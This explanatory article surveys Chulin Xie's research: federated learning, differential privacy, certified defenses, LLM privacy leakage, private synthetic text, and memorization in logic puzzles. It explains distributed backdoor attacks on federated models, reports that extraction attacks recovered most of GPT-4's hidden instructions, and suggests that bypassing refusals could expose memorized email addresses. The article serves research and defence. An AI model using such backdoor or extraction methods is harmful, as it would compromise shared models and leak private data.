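# Chulin Xie: career and research on trustworthy machine learning

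## Education, internships, collaborators and current role

Chulin Xie is a computer scientist who works on trustworthy machine learning, research on whether models stay private, robust, fair and safe as well as accurate. She earned her PhD at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign under Bo Li and is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind in London. Most of her early papers concern federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model without sharing their data. Since 2023 she has worked increasingly on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

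On her homepage, as of December 2025, Xie says she works at DeepMind on Gemini and trustworthy agents, meaning AI systems that act through software tools instead of only answering questions. She gives no start date. In October 2025, an older version of the page still listed her as a PhD candidate, although her dissertation dates from July 2025. The Siebel School's *Chulin Xie*, a short profile from Illinois's computing school, also dates from her student years.

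### Education

Xie was writing papers with Li before she moved to Illinois. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), presented at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, showed that several attackers in federated learning can each plant one piece of a hidden trigger. Xie was then affiliated with Zhejiang University in China, and her co-authors were Keli Huang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research, and Li. The paper lists Xie's affiliation but not her degree or field of study. By March 2021 she was publishing under an Illinois affiliation.

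Xie's doctoral dissertation, *Improving trustworthiness in machine learning* (2025), is organized around privacy, robustness and generalization. Li directed it and chaired the committee, whose other members were David Forsyth, Heng Ji, Sanmi Koyejo, Ce Zhang and Han Zhao. The last three had all written papers with Xie. In the abstract, she says she uses differentially private mechanisms for privacy and certifiably robust algorithms for robustness. The mechanisms limit how much an output can reveal about any one person, and the algorithms come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a prediction. She is less specific about generalization, a model's performance on cases unlike those it trained on, and describes her aim as finding failures and addressing them. Her published papers suggest a reason, since they include theorems on privacy and robustness, while much of her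 work on how language models generalize is experimental.

### Internships

Xie lists a student researcher role at Google Research and research internships at Microsoft Research and NVIDIA Research. Footnotes in two papers link the NVIDIA internship and the Google role to particular projects.

The NVIDIA project was about personalizing federated learning, which normally produces one model for all participants. A single model works badly when the participants' data differ, as they would between two hospitals with different patients and scanners. Some methods available at the time let participants have personal models, but each participant had to train a full copy of the shared model as well, which doubles the memory needed. Other methods split a single model into shared and private parts, and tended to overfit the local data.

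Xie, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *PERADA*, start from a pretrained model and leave it unchanged. Participants train only adapters, small sets of extra parameters inserted into that model. Participant $m$ chooses its personal adapter $v_m$ by solving

$$\min_{v_m}\; \mathcal{L}_m(u, v_m) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|v_m - w\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_m$ is the error on the participant's own data, $u$ stands for the frozen parameters and $w$ is a global adapter common to all. The second term penalizes a personal adapter for drifting away from the global one, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. To build $w$, each participant trains another adapter and sends it to the server. The server averages the predictions that these adapters give on a pool of unlabeled public data, then trains $w$ to reproduce the averages.

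With 12.6% of the usual trainable parameters, the method beat earlier ones by 4.85% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and by 5.23% on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs corrupted with noise, blur and similar distortions. The paper's theory requires the public data to resemble the data the model will later be used on, which is much easier to arrange for photographs than for medical records.

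Xie contributed to *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) while interning at Google. The nine authors are listed alphabetically, so her eighth place doesn't indicate how much she contributed. The team studied whether an LLM that has learned a fact in one language can use it in another. They mixed languages within single multiple-choice questions, because a model given a test entirely in French may have learned the same facts in French. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.82% in English to 68.61% when the question and the answer options were each in a randomly chosen language.

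Some of that drop evidently came from a bias towards English options rather than a failure to carry knowledge across languages. Accuracy fell most when only the correct option was in a foreign language, and it rose above the all-English score when only one wrong option was. A better-controlled experiment used facts about 200 invented authors, which no model could have learned elsewhere. After further training on those facts in English, the models still answered best in English. They had also done best in English before that training, so general fluency may account for part of the gap. Further training on mixed-language text narrowed the gap, even when the text was unrelated to the test.

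*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on whether language models memorize logic puzzles, probably dates from the same period. Six of its nine authors worked at Google, and four of those six also worked on the crosslingual study.

The Microsoft internship is harder to match to a paper, because two quite different ones could have come out of it. *Style-based Point Generator with Adversarial Rendering for Point Cloud Completion* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021), written with four researchers at Microsoft Research Asia, is about repairing 3D scans, an unusual topic in her career. Depth cameras and laser scanners record an object as a cloud of points, usually with parts missing. The team's network compresses the partial scan into a code of 4,096 numbers and uses the code to bend 32 flat patches into a complete surface. It feeds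 the code into its internal layers, an idea borrowed from the image generator StyleGAN, whereas earlier networks supplied such a code only at the input. The system then renders the completed object as depth images from eight viewpoints. A second network is trained to distinguish these images from renderings of real shapes, and the first is trained to make its shapes harder to tell apart from real ones. On the ShapeNet collection of 3D models, the average error was about 6% lower than that of the best earlier method in the comparison. Xie shared first authorship with Chuxin Wang of the University of Science and Technology of China.

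The other candidate, *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2024), is much closer to her dissertation. It describes a way to generate artificial text that can stand in for private documents, and nine of its twelve authors worked at Microsoft Research. Its subject and date make it the more likely match, but that is an inference from the author list.

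### Collaborators

The *Research* page on Xie's website lists 17 papers from 2020 to 2024. Li co-authored 14 of them. Xie is sole first author of six and shares first authorship of four more, which is a fair measure of how much of the work she led.

Her longest collaboration outside Illinois is with Pin-Yu Chen. After the 2020 attack paper, they wrote three more on federated learning: a certified defense against backdoors (2021), a study of how privacy protection affects robustness to poisoned data (2023), and a method that reduces communication when participants hold different information about the same people (2024). They also co-wrote *Ring-A-Bell!*, which tests whether image generators can still produce concepts that their developers tried to remove.

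Qinbin Li co-wrote two of those federated learning papers and led another on training decision trees across participants. Li, Xie and Junyuan Hong shared first authorship of LLM-PBE, an assessment of data privacy in language models. Sanmi Koyejo, who later served on Xie's dissertation committee, worked with her on robustness in 2022 and 2023.

Boxin Wang worked with Xie on two papers from 2023, one on Xie's earlier subject and one on her later subject. FOCUS concerns fairness among participants in federated learning. DecodingTrust is a wide-ranging test of GPT models, and Wang is the first of its six equal lead authors. Koyejo, the security researcher Dawn Song and Zinan Lin of Microsoft Research also worked on DecodingTrust. Song and Lin worked with Xie again on RedCode (2024), which tests how code agents handle risky requests, and Lin was second author on the synthetic text paper.

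Xie's teams also grew with the move to language models. Her 2020 attack paper and 2021 defense paper had four authors each. DecodingTrust had 19, and MMDT, a 2025 successor for models that handle images as well as text, had 25, seven of them marked as sharing the lead. Her own contribution is therefore harder to isolate in the later work.

### Awards and public activity

Xie has received two personal honors. In 2024 the University of Maryland Center for Machine Learning named her a Rising Star in Machine Learning. The program invites early-career researchers from underrepresented backgrounds to present their work, and it pays their travel costs and a $500 honorarium. It accepted six of 85 applicants that year, according to UMIACS's *Rising Stars Workshop Engages Diverse Voices in Machine Learning* (2024), an article from the university's institute for advanced computer studies. Xie presented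 remotely. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a separate program with a similar name.

She also holds an IBM PhD Fellowship, which IBM gives to doctoral students working on problems that matter to the company. The Siebel School's list of Illinois recipients, *IBM PhD Fellowship*, lists her under 2024–2025, while Xie gives the year as 2025. Both dates probably refer to the same award. Tseng (2025), in *Yeonju Ro Earns 2024 IBM PhD Fellowship*, reported a Texas student's "2024" fellowship only in March 2025, so IBM's label seems to run a year behind the announcement. Michigan State University, which also had a winner in the 2024 round, reported hundreds of applications from 76 universities in 11 countries, 24 fellows worldwide, and a grant of $40,000.

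Her other two listed honors are for papers, so she shares them with her coauthors. DecodingTrust won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2023 at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. According to Xie, LLM-PBE, which has 13 authors, was a finalist for best research paper at the database conference VLDB in 2024.

Xie sets out no views on AI risk or policy on her homepage. The nearest thing to a public position is an ICLR 2025 workshop, *Will Synthetic Data Finally Solve the Data Access Problem?*, which she organized with six others, including Xu and Kairouz. The organizers write that models improve with large and varied data, but that some sources raise privacy, fairness, copyright and safety concerns. They jointly ask how far synthetic data can get around the problem, which is more a research question than a policy stance.

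### Four terms

**Federated learning** proceeds in rounds. As Xie and colleagues describe it, a central server sends the current shared model $G^t$ to $n$ selected participants. Participant $i$ trains it further on local data, arrives at a new model $L_i^{t+1}$, and returns only the difference between the two. The server then updates the shared model:

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

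The number $\eta$ controls how far the shared model moves in each round. If $\eta = 1$, the new shared model is the average of the participants' models. Developers have used the approach for next-word prediction on keyboards, so that users don't have to upload everything they type. But because the server never sees the data behind an update, it cannot check whether a participant has tampered with that data.

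Nor does keeping data at home guarantee privacy, since a finished model can still give away details of the records it learned from. **Differential privacy** puts a number on that leakage. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that are identical except that one contains a single extra record, and let $M$ be an algorithm with some randomness in it. In the definition that Xie and colleagues use, $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

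$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

If an outcome has a 1% chance of occurring without a particular person's record, adding the record can raise that chance to at most about 2.7% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 55% at $\varepsilon = 4$, ignoring $\delta$, a small extra allowance. Small differences in $\varepsilon$ therefore matter a great deal, and a claim of differential privacy means little without the value of $\varepsilon$. Algorithms usually meet the condition by adding random noise, which reduces accuracy. Once an output satisfies it, further processing cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again.

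A **large language model** is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeatedly predicting and adding the next word or part of a word. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers can adjust them further by training the model on a smaller, more specialized set of examples, which is called fine-tuning.

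A **code agent** is an LLM connected to tools that let it run the code it writes and act on the results. Given a request, the model writes a program or command, the surrounding software executes it and returns the output, and the model then produces the next step. A code agent with access to a folder can erase it, while a chatbot can only write the command for someone else to run.

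## Attacks on federated learning and guarantees against them

Federated learning gives every participant some control over a model that all of them will use. The server averages their updates without seeing the data behind them, so it can't check that data for tampering. It also can't simply discard unusual updates, because honest participants hold different data and their updates differ too.

A backdoor attack exploits this. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training examples and changes their labels to one the attacker has chosen. The trained model gives that label whenever the trigger appears but handles ordinary inputs normally, so testing its accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't reveal the attack.

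### A trigger in several pieces

In earlier attacks, every malicious participant trained on the same complete trigger. In *DBA*, Xie and colleagues split the trigger into pieces and had each attacker train on one. The averaged model responded more strongly to the complete trigger than to any single piece, even though no participant had trained on all of it.

The team used four datasets. One held 1.8 million consumer loan records, with each US state's records going to one participant. The others were the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and Tiny-ImageNet (a more varied set with 200 categories). For comparison, a single attacker planted the complete trigger, altering about the same total number of pixels. In one version of the test, each attacker acted only once, and honest training then gradually weakened the backdoor. On MNIST, 50 rounds after such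 an attack, the trigger still worked 89% of the time if four attackers had planted it in pieces, compared with 21% if one attacker had planted it whole.

When the attackers kept poisoning round after round, the split attack also got past two defenses, RFA and FoolsGold. RFA replaces the average with a kind of median so that outliers count for less. FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose updates keep resembling each other. On MNIST with FoolsGold, the split attack had reached 91.55% success by round 30, compared with 2.91% for the single attacker.

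These experiments compared four attackers with one (three with one for the loans), and more attackers send more poisoned updates whether or not they split the trigger. The paper's appendix includes a fairer comparison, in which the single attacker attacked as often as the group but used proportionally fewer poisoned examples each time. Splitting the trigger then did better on the loans and MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Another version reduced the attacker's dataset instead, and splitting still did better.

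Six years later, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, ran the missing comparison, in which several attackers all use the complete trigger. Across 875 training runs, adding attackers raised the success rate by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setup. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally. They also reproduced the one-time attack on CIFAR-10. After 100 honest rounds, the success rate was 8.5 points higher with four attackers using pieces of the trigger than with one attacker using the whole trigger, much as the 2020 paper had reported. With four attackers using the whole trigger, it was 22.8 points higher than with one, so the advantage came mostly from the number of attackers.

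The review also found that models trained on pieces of the trigger responded to their best single piece at a median of 86% of the rate for the complete trigger, compared with 19% for models trained on the whole trigger. Splitting the trigger seems to plant several partly working triggers rather than one that the averaging assembles. A defense could therefore remove the complete trigger and leave a working piece behind, but none of the 15 published evaluations that Lian and colleagues examined had checked for this. They tested three ways of repairing a poisoned model and found no piece that still worked after the complete trigger had stopped working.

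### Certifying a prediction with noise

Developers of defenses like RFA and FoolsGold test them against known attacks, and a new attack may get through. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, wanted a proof instead. For a given input, their method certifies that the model's answer is the one it would have given without the attack, provided that the attack stays within a stated size. The server does all the extra work, so malicious participants cannot skip it:

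1. After averaging the updates, the server treats the model's parameters as one long vector. If its length exceeds a limit $\rho$, the server shrinks it to that length.
2. The server adds random noise of strength $\sigma$ to every parameter and sends out the noisy model for the next round.
3. After the last round, the server makes 1,000 copies of the finished model, each with its own random noise.
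4. The copies vote on each input, and the most common answer wins. If the lead is too small to be statistically reliable, the system abstains.

The proof imagines two training runs that are identical except that one suffers the attack. Because of the noise, each run leads to a cloud of possible models rather than a single one. The attack pushes the clouds apart, by an amount that the proof bounds, and every later round of honest training, shrinking and noise brings them closer together. The second half of the proof concerns the vote. If the winning answer has a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up $p_B$, the clouds must be at least a certain distance apart before the winner can change. Combining the two results gives the largest change to the poisoned examples that the prediction is certain to survive. For a single attacker, it is

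$$\text{limit} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,L\,a}\,\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{c}}$$

$a$ is the attacker's influence, which is the product of the weight of the attacker's update in the average, the factor by which the attacker enlarges that update, the amount of local training and the share of poisoned examples. $L$ measures how sharply training reacts to a change in the data. $c$, which is between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the bound on the attack's effect that remains after the later rounds. It falls with more noise, a tighter limit on the parameters or more rounds.

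A clearer vote raises the limit moderately. If the winner's share rises from 70% to 90% and the runner-up's falls from 10% to 5%, the limit grows by about half. Adding a second, identical attacker halves the limit.

Experiments on the loan records, MNIST and a larger set of handwritten letters and digits matched the formula. Stronger attacks lowered the limit, and more participants raised it. Replacing the plain average with RFA also raised it a great deal, even though the split attack had beaten RFA. That attack used many inconspicuous updates, whereas the certificate concerns a single round of enlarged updates, which are much easier for RFA to detect.

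Adding more noise during training let Xie and colleagues certify larger changes but made the model less accurate. The noise in the final vote did little harm. They show the loss in accuracy as curves rather than a single figure. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, an outside test from 2023, found the same trade-off.

The theorem also rests on restrictive assumptions. All the attackers must attack in the same round, whereas those in the one-time version of DBA took turns. The paper sketches an extension to repeated attacks but doesn't test it. The training error must also be convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a single bowl. This is true of logistic regression, the simple model used in the experiments, but not of neural networks in general.

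### A guarantee that comes with privacy

Because differential privacy limits the influence of any one person's data, it also limits the damage one attacker can do. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022), presented at the security conference CCS in 2023, derives a robustness certificate from this limit. In the main version, the server clips each participant's update to a maximum size and adds noise to the sum, so the privacy parameter ε covers everything one participant contributes.

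Suppose that the model's expected confidence, averaged over the randomness of training, is 0.8 for the top class and 0.1 for the runner-up, and that ε is 0.5. Leave out δ for now. One poisoned participant can divide the top class's confidence by at most $e^{0.5}$ and multiply the runner-up's by at most the same factor. For $k$ participants the factor is $e^{0.5k}$, so the prediction holds as long as

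$$0.8\,e^{-0.5k} > 0.1\,e^{0.5k}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad k < \frac{\ln(0.8/0.1)}{2 \times 0.5} \approx 2.08$$

With two poisoned participants, the top class keeps at least 0.29 and the runner-up reaches at most 0.27, so the answer just survives. With three, the bounds are 0.18 and 0.45, and the guarantee is gone. The paper's general formula, for confidences $F_A$ and $F_B$, includes δ:

$$k < K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{F_A\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

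If δ is zero, the factors $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ cancel and the formula reduces to the simple version. With δ = 0.0029, the value in the team's main image experiments, $K$ is about 2.04, so the certificate still covers two participants.

This result needs no assumption about the shape of the training error. It holds for a given number of poisoned participants, whatever they do, including planting a trigger, swapping labels or tampering with their updates directly.

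Lowering ε has two opposing effects on the number of attackers that can be certified. It raises the number because ε is in the denominator, but it also requires more noise, which makes the model's predictions less confident and narrows the gap between $F_A$ and $F_B$. An intermediate value is therefore best. The team trained models to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, airplanes and birds, and positive and negative tweets, with 200 participants in each image task and 805 in the tweet task. The largest certifiable number of attackers came at an ε of about 0.63 for the digits, 0.15 for the airplanes and birds, and 0.22 for the tweets.

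On the digits, a model with that ε kept 97% accuracy, and some of its predictions could be certified against about four attackers, or 2% of the participants. The paper elsewhere gives a maximum of about five at an ε near 0.4, so the figure of four is approximate. Telling 0 from 1 is also one of the easiest image recognition tasks.

Xie and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the attacker's error, which measures how far an attack falls short of its goal. Stronger privacy consistently raised this bound, so it makes attacks harder even where it leaves the model too uncertain to certify its predictions. The bound was close to the error of real attacks when there were few attackers, but far below it when there were many, so better attacks or tighter proofs may be possible.

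Certifying predictions weakens the privacy guarantee. Nobody can calculate the expected confidence exactly, so the team estimated it by training up to 1,000 separate private models, each of which uses the private data again and adds to the total ε. In one example, certifying airplane and bird predictions against four attackers, at a statistical confidence of 80%, brought the total to 10.15. At that level, the definition allows one participant to make an outcome about 25,000 times more likely, which is hardly a privacy guarantee. An operator who trains only one model keeps the privacy but has only a very rough idea of which predictions the theorem covers. The method also requires a trustworthy server, because the server sees every update before it adds the noise.

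### Bounded guarantees and newer attacks

Both certificates hold only up to a stated limit, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within it. The 2026 review strengthens this objection. If the number of attackers matters most, the privacy-based certificate at least limits the right quantity, but its limit of four participants in 200 is low. Someone who controls many hacked devices or registers fake participants could easily exceed it.

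*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an attack called Chameleon whose backdoor keeps working after the attackers have left. This doesn't contradict the CRFL theorem, which depends on fresh noise in every round, but it suggests that honest training alone won't reliably remove a backdoor. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) is about backdoor attacks on differentially private federated learning. To succeed despite a correct certificate, such an attack has to use more participants than the certificate covers or violate one of its assumptions, such as an honest server.

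Defenses without proven guarantees work well on easy tasks and less well on harder ones. Lian and colleagues tested three that filter or reweight suspicious updates. On two sets of simple grayscale images, all three kept attack success below 3%. On CIFAR-10, attackers who shared the complete trigger succeeded between 9% and 28% of the time. Clipping updates and adding noise, the basic steps of private training, worked much less well on CIFAR-10. With noise light enough to reduce accuracy by less than one point, the attack still succeeded 71% of the time. A useful certificate requires far more noise, so a strong guarantee currently can't be had with so small a loss of accuracy.

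An operator can use both kinds of defense together. The privacy-based certificate remains valid when the server also filters updates, as long as the whole procedure still satisfies differential privacy. The certificate then covers attacks up to the certified number, including new kinds of attack, and the filter can deal with many larger attacks.

### When participants' data differ

Uneven data also weakens the certificates. When the team made the participants' data less alike, the privacy-based method could certify protection against fewer attackers, because the shared model's predictions had lower confidence. Three of Xie's other papers deal with differences between participants in settings without attackers.

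PerAda, the personalization method from her NVIDIA internship, gives each participant a small personal adapter on top of a shared model. Earlier methods that personalized only part of a model often did badly on unfamiliar data. Xie and colleagues argue that the shared part was too small to absorb the participants' combined knowledge, while the personal part mostly learned local peculiarities. PerAda generalized better than those methods even when the server did not train the global adapter on the participants' averaged predictions, and adding that training improved the results further.

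*FOCUS* (2022) measures fairness by how far the model falls short of the best achievable result for each participant, so that participants with inherently difficult data don't count as unfairly treated. It groups similar participants to even out the shortfalls. *Improving Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning by Efficient Communication with ADMM* (first posted in 2022) addresses the case where participants hold different information about the same people. It reduces their communication with an optimization method that breaks a large problem into smaller ones.

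## Privacy and memorization in language models

Language models memorize some of their training text and can repeat it. This can leak private information, such as a person's email address. If the text includes test questions and their answers, it can also make a model look more capable than it is. Xie worked on both problems in 2024. Two of the papers concern private data, and two examine whether a correct answer shows that a model can use what it has learned.

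### Measuring leaks

*LLM-PBE* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit that tests language models for leaks of four kinds of data. It uses about 500,000 emails by employees of Enron, the failed energy company, to test for leaks of personal details. It uses Python code from 22,133 public repositories to represent copyrighted work, and 11,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights to represent specialist records. It also tests whether models reveal the hidden instructions that developers write to customize a chatbot. The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, several versions of Claude, and open models such as Llama-2 and Pythia. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't describe current systems.

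To test for leaks of personal details, the toolkit gives the model the text that preceded a detail in the original and counts how often the model reproduces the detail exactly. Another test predicts whether a particular document was in the training data. Its score is the chance that it rates a training document as more likely to have been in the data than an outside one, so 50% is no better than guessing. For hidden instructions, the toolkit scores the similarity of the model's output to the original from 0 to 100.

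Larger models leaked more. Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters completed 3.54% of the Enron addresses, and the version with 70 billion completed 4.59%, so a tenfold increase in size raised leakage by about 30%. The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison because their developers trained every size on the same data, including the Enron emails, in the same order. Their leakage also rose with size, and it rose as training continued. They almost never completed addresses from a set of invented emails in the same format, which means they had memorized the real ones.

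Claude 2.1 completed 0.42% of the addresses, compared with 3.39% for GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues attribute the lower rate to Anthropic's safety training. If they are right, the model may still have memorized the addresses, and bypassing its refusals could reveal them.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than model size. After four passes through the court cases, the smallest Llama-2 completed 10.4% of names, up from 0.81%, and 19.2% of locations, up from 2.6%. The team counted only details that appeared once. Locations and dates near the end of a document leaked most, although the team warns about the beginnings of sentences in the paper's introduction. The team suspects that the model pays more attention to later details. A simpler explanation is that later details have more text before them, which gives the model more context for predicting them.

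The toolkit also compares two ways of protecting the court cases used for fine-tuning. Scrubbing removes names and other personal details beforehand. Private training adds noise to achieve differential privacy, here with ε = 8.

| Protection | Details extracted | Score for detecting training documents | Prediction error on new text (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 95–98% | 7.53 |
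| Scrubbing | 4.0% | 74–87% | 14.01 |
| Private training | 3.2% | 49–51% | 8.02 |

Private training did better on every measure, with little loss of accuracy. The attacks in the toolkit did no better than chance, even though ε = 8 is a weak formal guarantee. The guarantee has to hold against the worst possible attack, whereas the toolkit runs only known ones.

Protecting the training data doesn't protect everything a model can reveal. When the team used the most effective of eight attacks on each set of hidden instructions, GPT-4 reproduced 80.7% of them almost completely. Adding an order to keep them secret lowered this to 79.3% at best. Models can also infer personal facts that nobody has told them, a privacy risk that requires no memorization and grows with a model's ability. Given three guesses, Claude 2.1 correctly inferred traits such as the writer's age or occupation from invented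 online comments 35.4% of the time, compared with 87.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Synthetic text from private votes

Private training requires access to a model's parameters, which companies don't give for models such as GPT-3.5. Even with an open model it takes a great deal of computing. Xie and colleagues found a way to produce private synthetic text by sending prompts to a model and leaving its parameters alone. They adapted Private Evolution, a method that Zinan Lin and others had developed for images:

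1. The LLM writes a pool of candidate texts. For restaurant reviews, some prompts might mention steakhouses and others bistros, to add variety.
2. A second model converts every text, private or synthetic, into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. Each private record votes for the nearest candidate.
3. The algorithm adds random noise to each candidate's vote count.
4. It keeps the candidates with the highest noisy counts. The LLM then rewrites each one several times, by paraphrasing it or by filling in words that the algorithm has blanked out.
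5. The winners and their rewritten versions become the next pool, and the voting starts again. The winners of the last round are the synthetic dataset.

If several private reviews praise pizzerias, they tend to vote for a candidate about pizza, and the next pool will contain more candidates like it.

The private records affect the outcome only through their votes. If $n_j$ of them choose candidate $j$, the rest of the algorithm receives only

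$$h_j = n_j + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Adding or removing a record changes one count by one, whatever the record says, so the algorithm can hide that change with a known amount of noise. The LLM sees only text that an LLM wrote. Because further processing can't weaken differential privacy, the rewriting is safe, and so is training any number of models on the finished text. Each round does hold another vote, however, and these costs add up, so more rounds require more noise for the same ε.

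The privacy guarantee covers a single record, so it protects someone who wrote ten of the reviews less well than someone who wrote one. It also does not cover text the LLM memorized in its own training. Because such text could inflate the results, the team supplemented Yelp reviews with two newer collections, peer reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2023 and medical abstracts from August 2023.

They then trained smaller models on the synthetic text and tested them on real text. The table gives accuracy at ε = 1, except in the last row.

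| What the smaller model learned from | Star rating (Yelp) | Research area (peer reviews) | Next word (medical abstracts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text, with private training | 66.8% | 30.5% | 30.4% |
| Synthetic text from a privately fine-tuned GPT-2-Large | 68.7% | 38.6% | 31.1% |
| Synthetic text from voting, GPT-2-Large | 66.5% | 38.1% | 27.2% |
| Synthetic text from voting, GPT-3.5 | 66.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
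| Real text, no privacy | 76.0% | 65.1% | 47.6% |

When both methods used GPT-2-Large to write the text, voting did slightly worse than private fine-tuning on the first two tasks and clearly worse on the medical abstracts. But voting also works with stronger models that outsiders can't fine-tune privately, and with GPT-3.5 it did better than private fine-tuning on both specialist collections. It also required much less computation. Producing 100,000 Yelp reviews with GPT-2-Large took 27 or 139 GPU hours, depending on the number of rewrites, compared with 1,771 for private fine-tuning.

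Some of the success comes from GPT-3.5 rather than from the voting. When the team skipped the voting and used whatever GPT-3.5 wrote from the prompts, accuracy on research areas was 34.4%, and voting without noise raised it to 45.4%. On the medical abstracts, voting without noise raised accuracy only from 31.9% to 32.7%, evidently because GPT-3.5 could already write medical abstracts. The method can select and rework what a model is able to write, but it can't add knowledge of a subject, so it should be least useful for private records unlike anything in the model's training data.

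### Memorized puzzles

To separate memory from reasoning, Xie and colleagues used puzzles about an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "we are both knights". If A were a knave, A's statement would be false, so B would be a knight. But B's statement would then be true, making A a knight, which is a contradiction. So A is a knight and B is a knave.

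Changing B's line to "we are of different kinds" reverses the answer. A can't be a knight, because B would then be a knave telling the truth, so A is the knave and B the knight. Someone who repeats the first answer from memory gets both people wrong, while someone who can reason finds the second puzzle about as easy as the first. The team's software generates puzzles with two to eight people, makes small changes like this and computes the new answers.

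The memorization score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in their original form but not after the change:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency})$$

Consistency is the fraction of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after the change, its consistency is 0.6 and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36.

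A high score alone doesn't prove memorization. A model that reasons correctly 70% of the time, with its errors falling at random, would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 without having memorized anything. Comparing training puzzles with new ones is therefore more informative. On puzzles with five or eight people, fine-tuned models were less consistent on training puzzles than on new ones, as expected if they had memorized some of them. On puzzles with three people, there was little difference.

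Before fine-tuning, no model except OpenAI's o1 solved more than 70% of two-person puzzles or 11% of eight-person ones. The newest model in the study, o1, solved 86% of puzzles with eight people and 67% with 18. The team then fine-tuned two weaker models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. Memorization scores on the eight-person training puzzles reached about 0.5.

The models also got better at puzzles they had never seen, even as their memorization score rose. Both can happen because the score multiplies accuracy on the training puzzles by the share of solved puzzles that the model fails after they are changed. If accuracy rises from 20% to 95% while that share drops from 80% to 50%, the model has become more consistent, but its score has tripled from 0.16 to about 0.48 because it solves so many more puzzles. In the experiments, the score likewise rose and the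 share fell as training continued.

The strongest evidence of reasoning comes from training models on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no explanations. After this training, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from about 1%. There are roughly 10²⁴ possible puzzles of that size, so it can't have been recalling memorized answers. Llama3-8B, trained the same way, solved 87% of three-person puzzles.

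An experiment with wrong answers is harder to interpret. The team reversed the role of at least one person in every training answer, and Llama3-8B still improved. They suggest that it learned from the roles they left correct. But if they chose the number of reversals evenly at random, more than half of the roles were wrong on average. Llama3-8B started near zero even on three-person puzzles, where guessing would give 12.5%, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to answer in the required format. GPT-4o-mini, the more capable model, did not improve when every training answer was wrong, but did when no more than half were.

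In *Reason to Rote* (2025), Du, Mondorf and colleagues suggest how memorization and reasoning can coexist. They trained models on reasoning tasks, including four-digit addition, with some wrong answers mixed in. The models memorized the wrong answers but still carried out the intermediate steps, so the memorization built on the reasoning rather than replacing it. However, *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) attributes up to 67% of the wrong words or word parts in models' written reasoning to memorization.

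The reasoning that Xie and colleagues found was not fully general. When they switched the roles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, the fine-tuned models solved almost none of the puzzles. The logic was the same, but the models evidently relied on what the word "knight" usually means. The team leaves open whether the models learned a general procedure or a set of shortcuts that happen to work on many puzzles.

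### Knowledge that stays in one language

Language models can similarly have trouble recalling a fact when asked in a different language from the one they learned it in. Chua and colleagues found this gap in the study from Xie's time at Google, which appeared at the language-modeling conference COLM in 2025. Poor translation doesn't explain it, because the main models they tested came within about two points of Google Translate on a standard quality score when translating into English.

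Telling the models to expect several languages didn't help. Showing them five solved examples raised their scores on both mixed-language and English questions. For Llama3-8B, the gap between the two was 11.9 points without examples and 13.4 with them. Fine-tuning on mixed-language Wikipedia text then reduced the gap to about 10.3. The training text was in five European languages, but it also improved answers to a Harry Potter quiz in other languages, including Bengali and Amharic.

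*Cross-Lingual Pitfalls* (Xu, 2025) reports accuracy drops of more than 50% in other languages across a wide range of models. The questions came from a method designed to find such weaknesses, so an ordinary user would see smaller drops on average.

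## Testing the safety of language models and code agents

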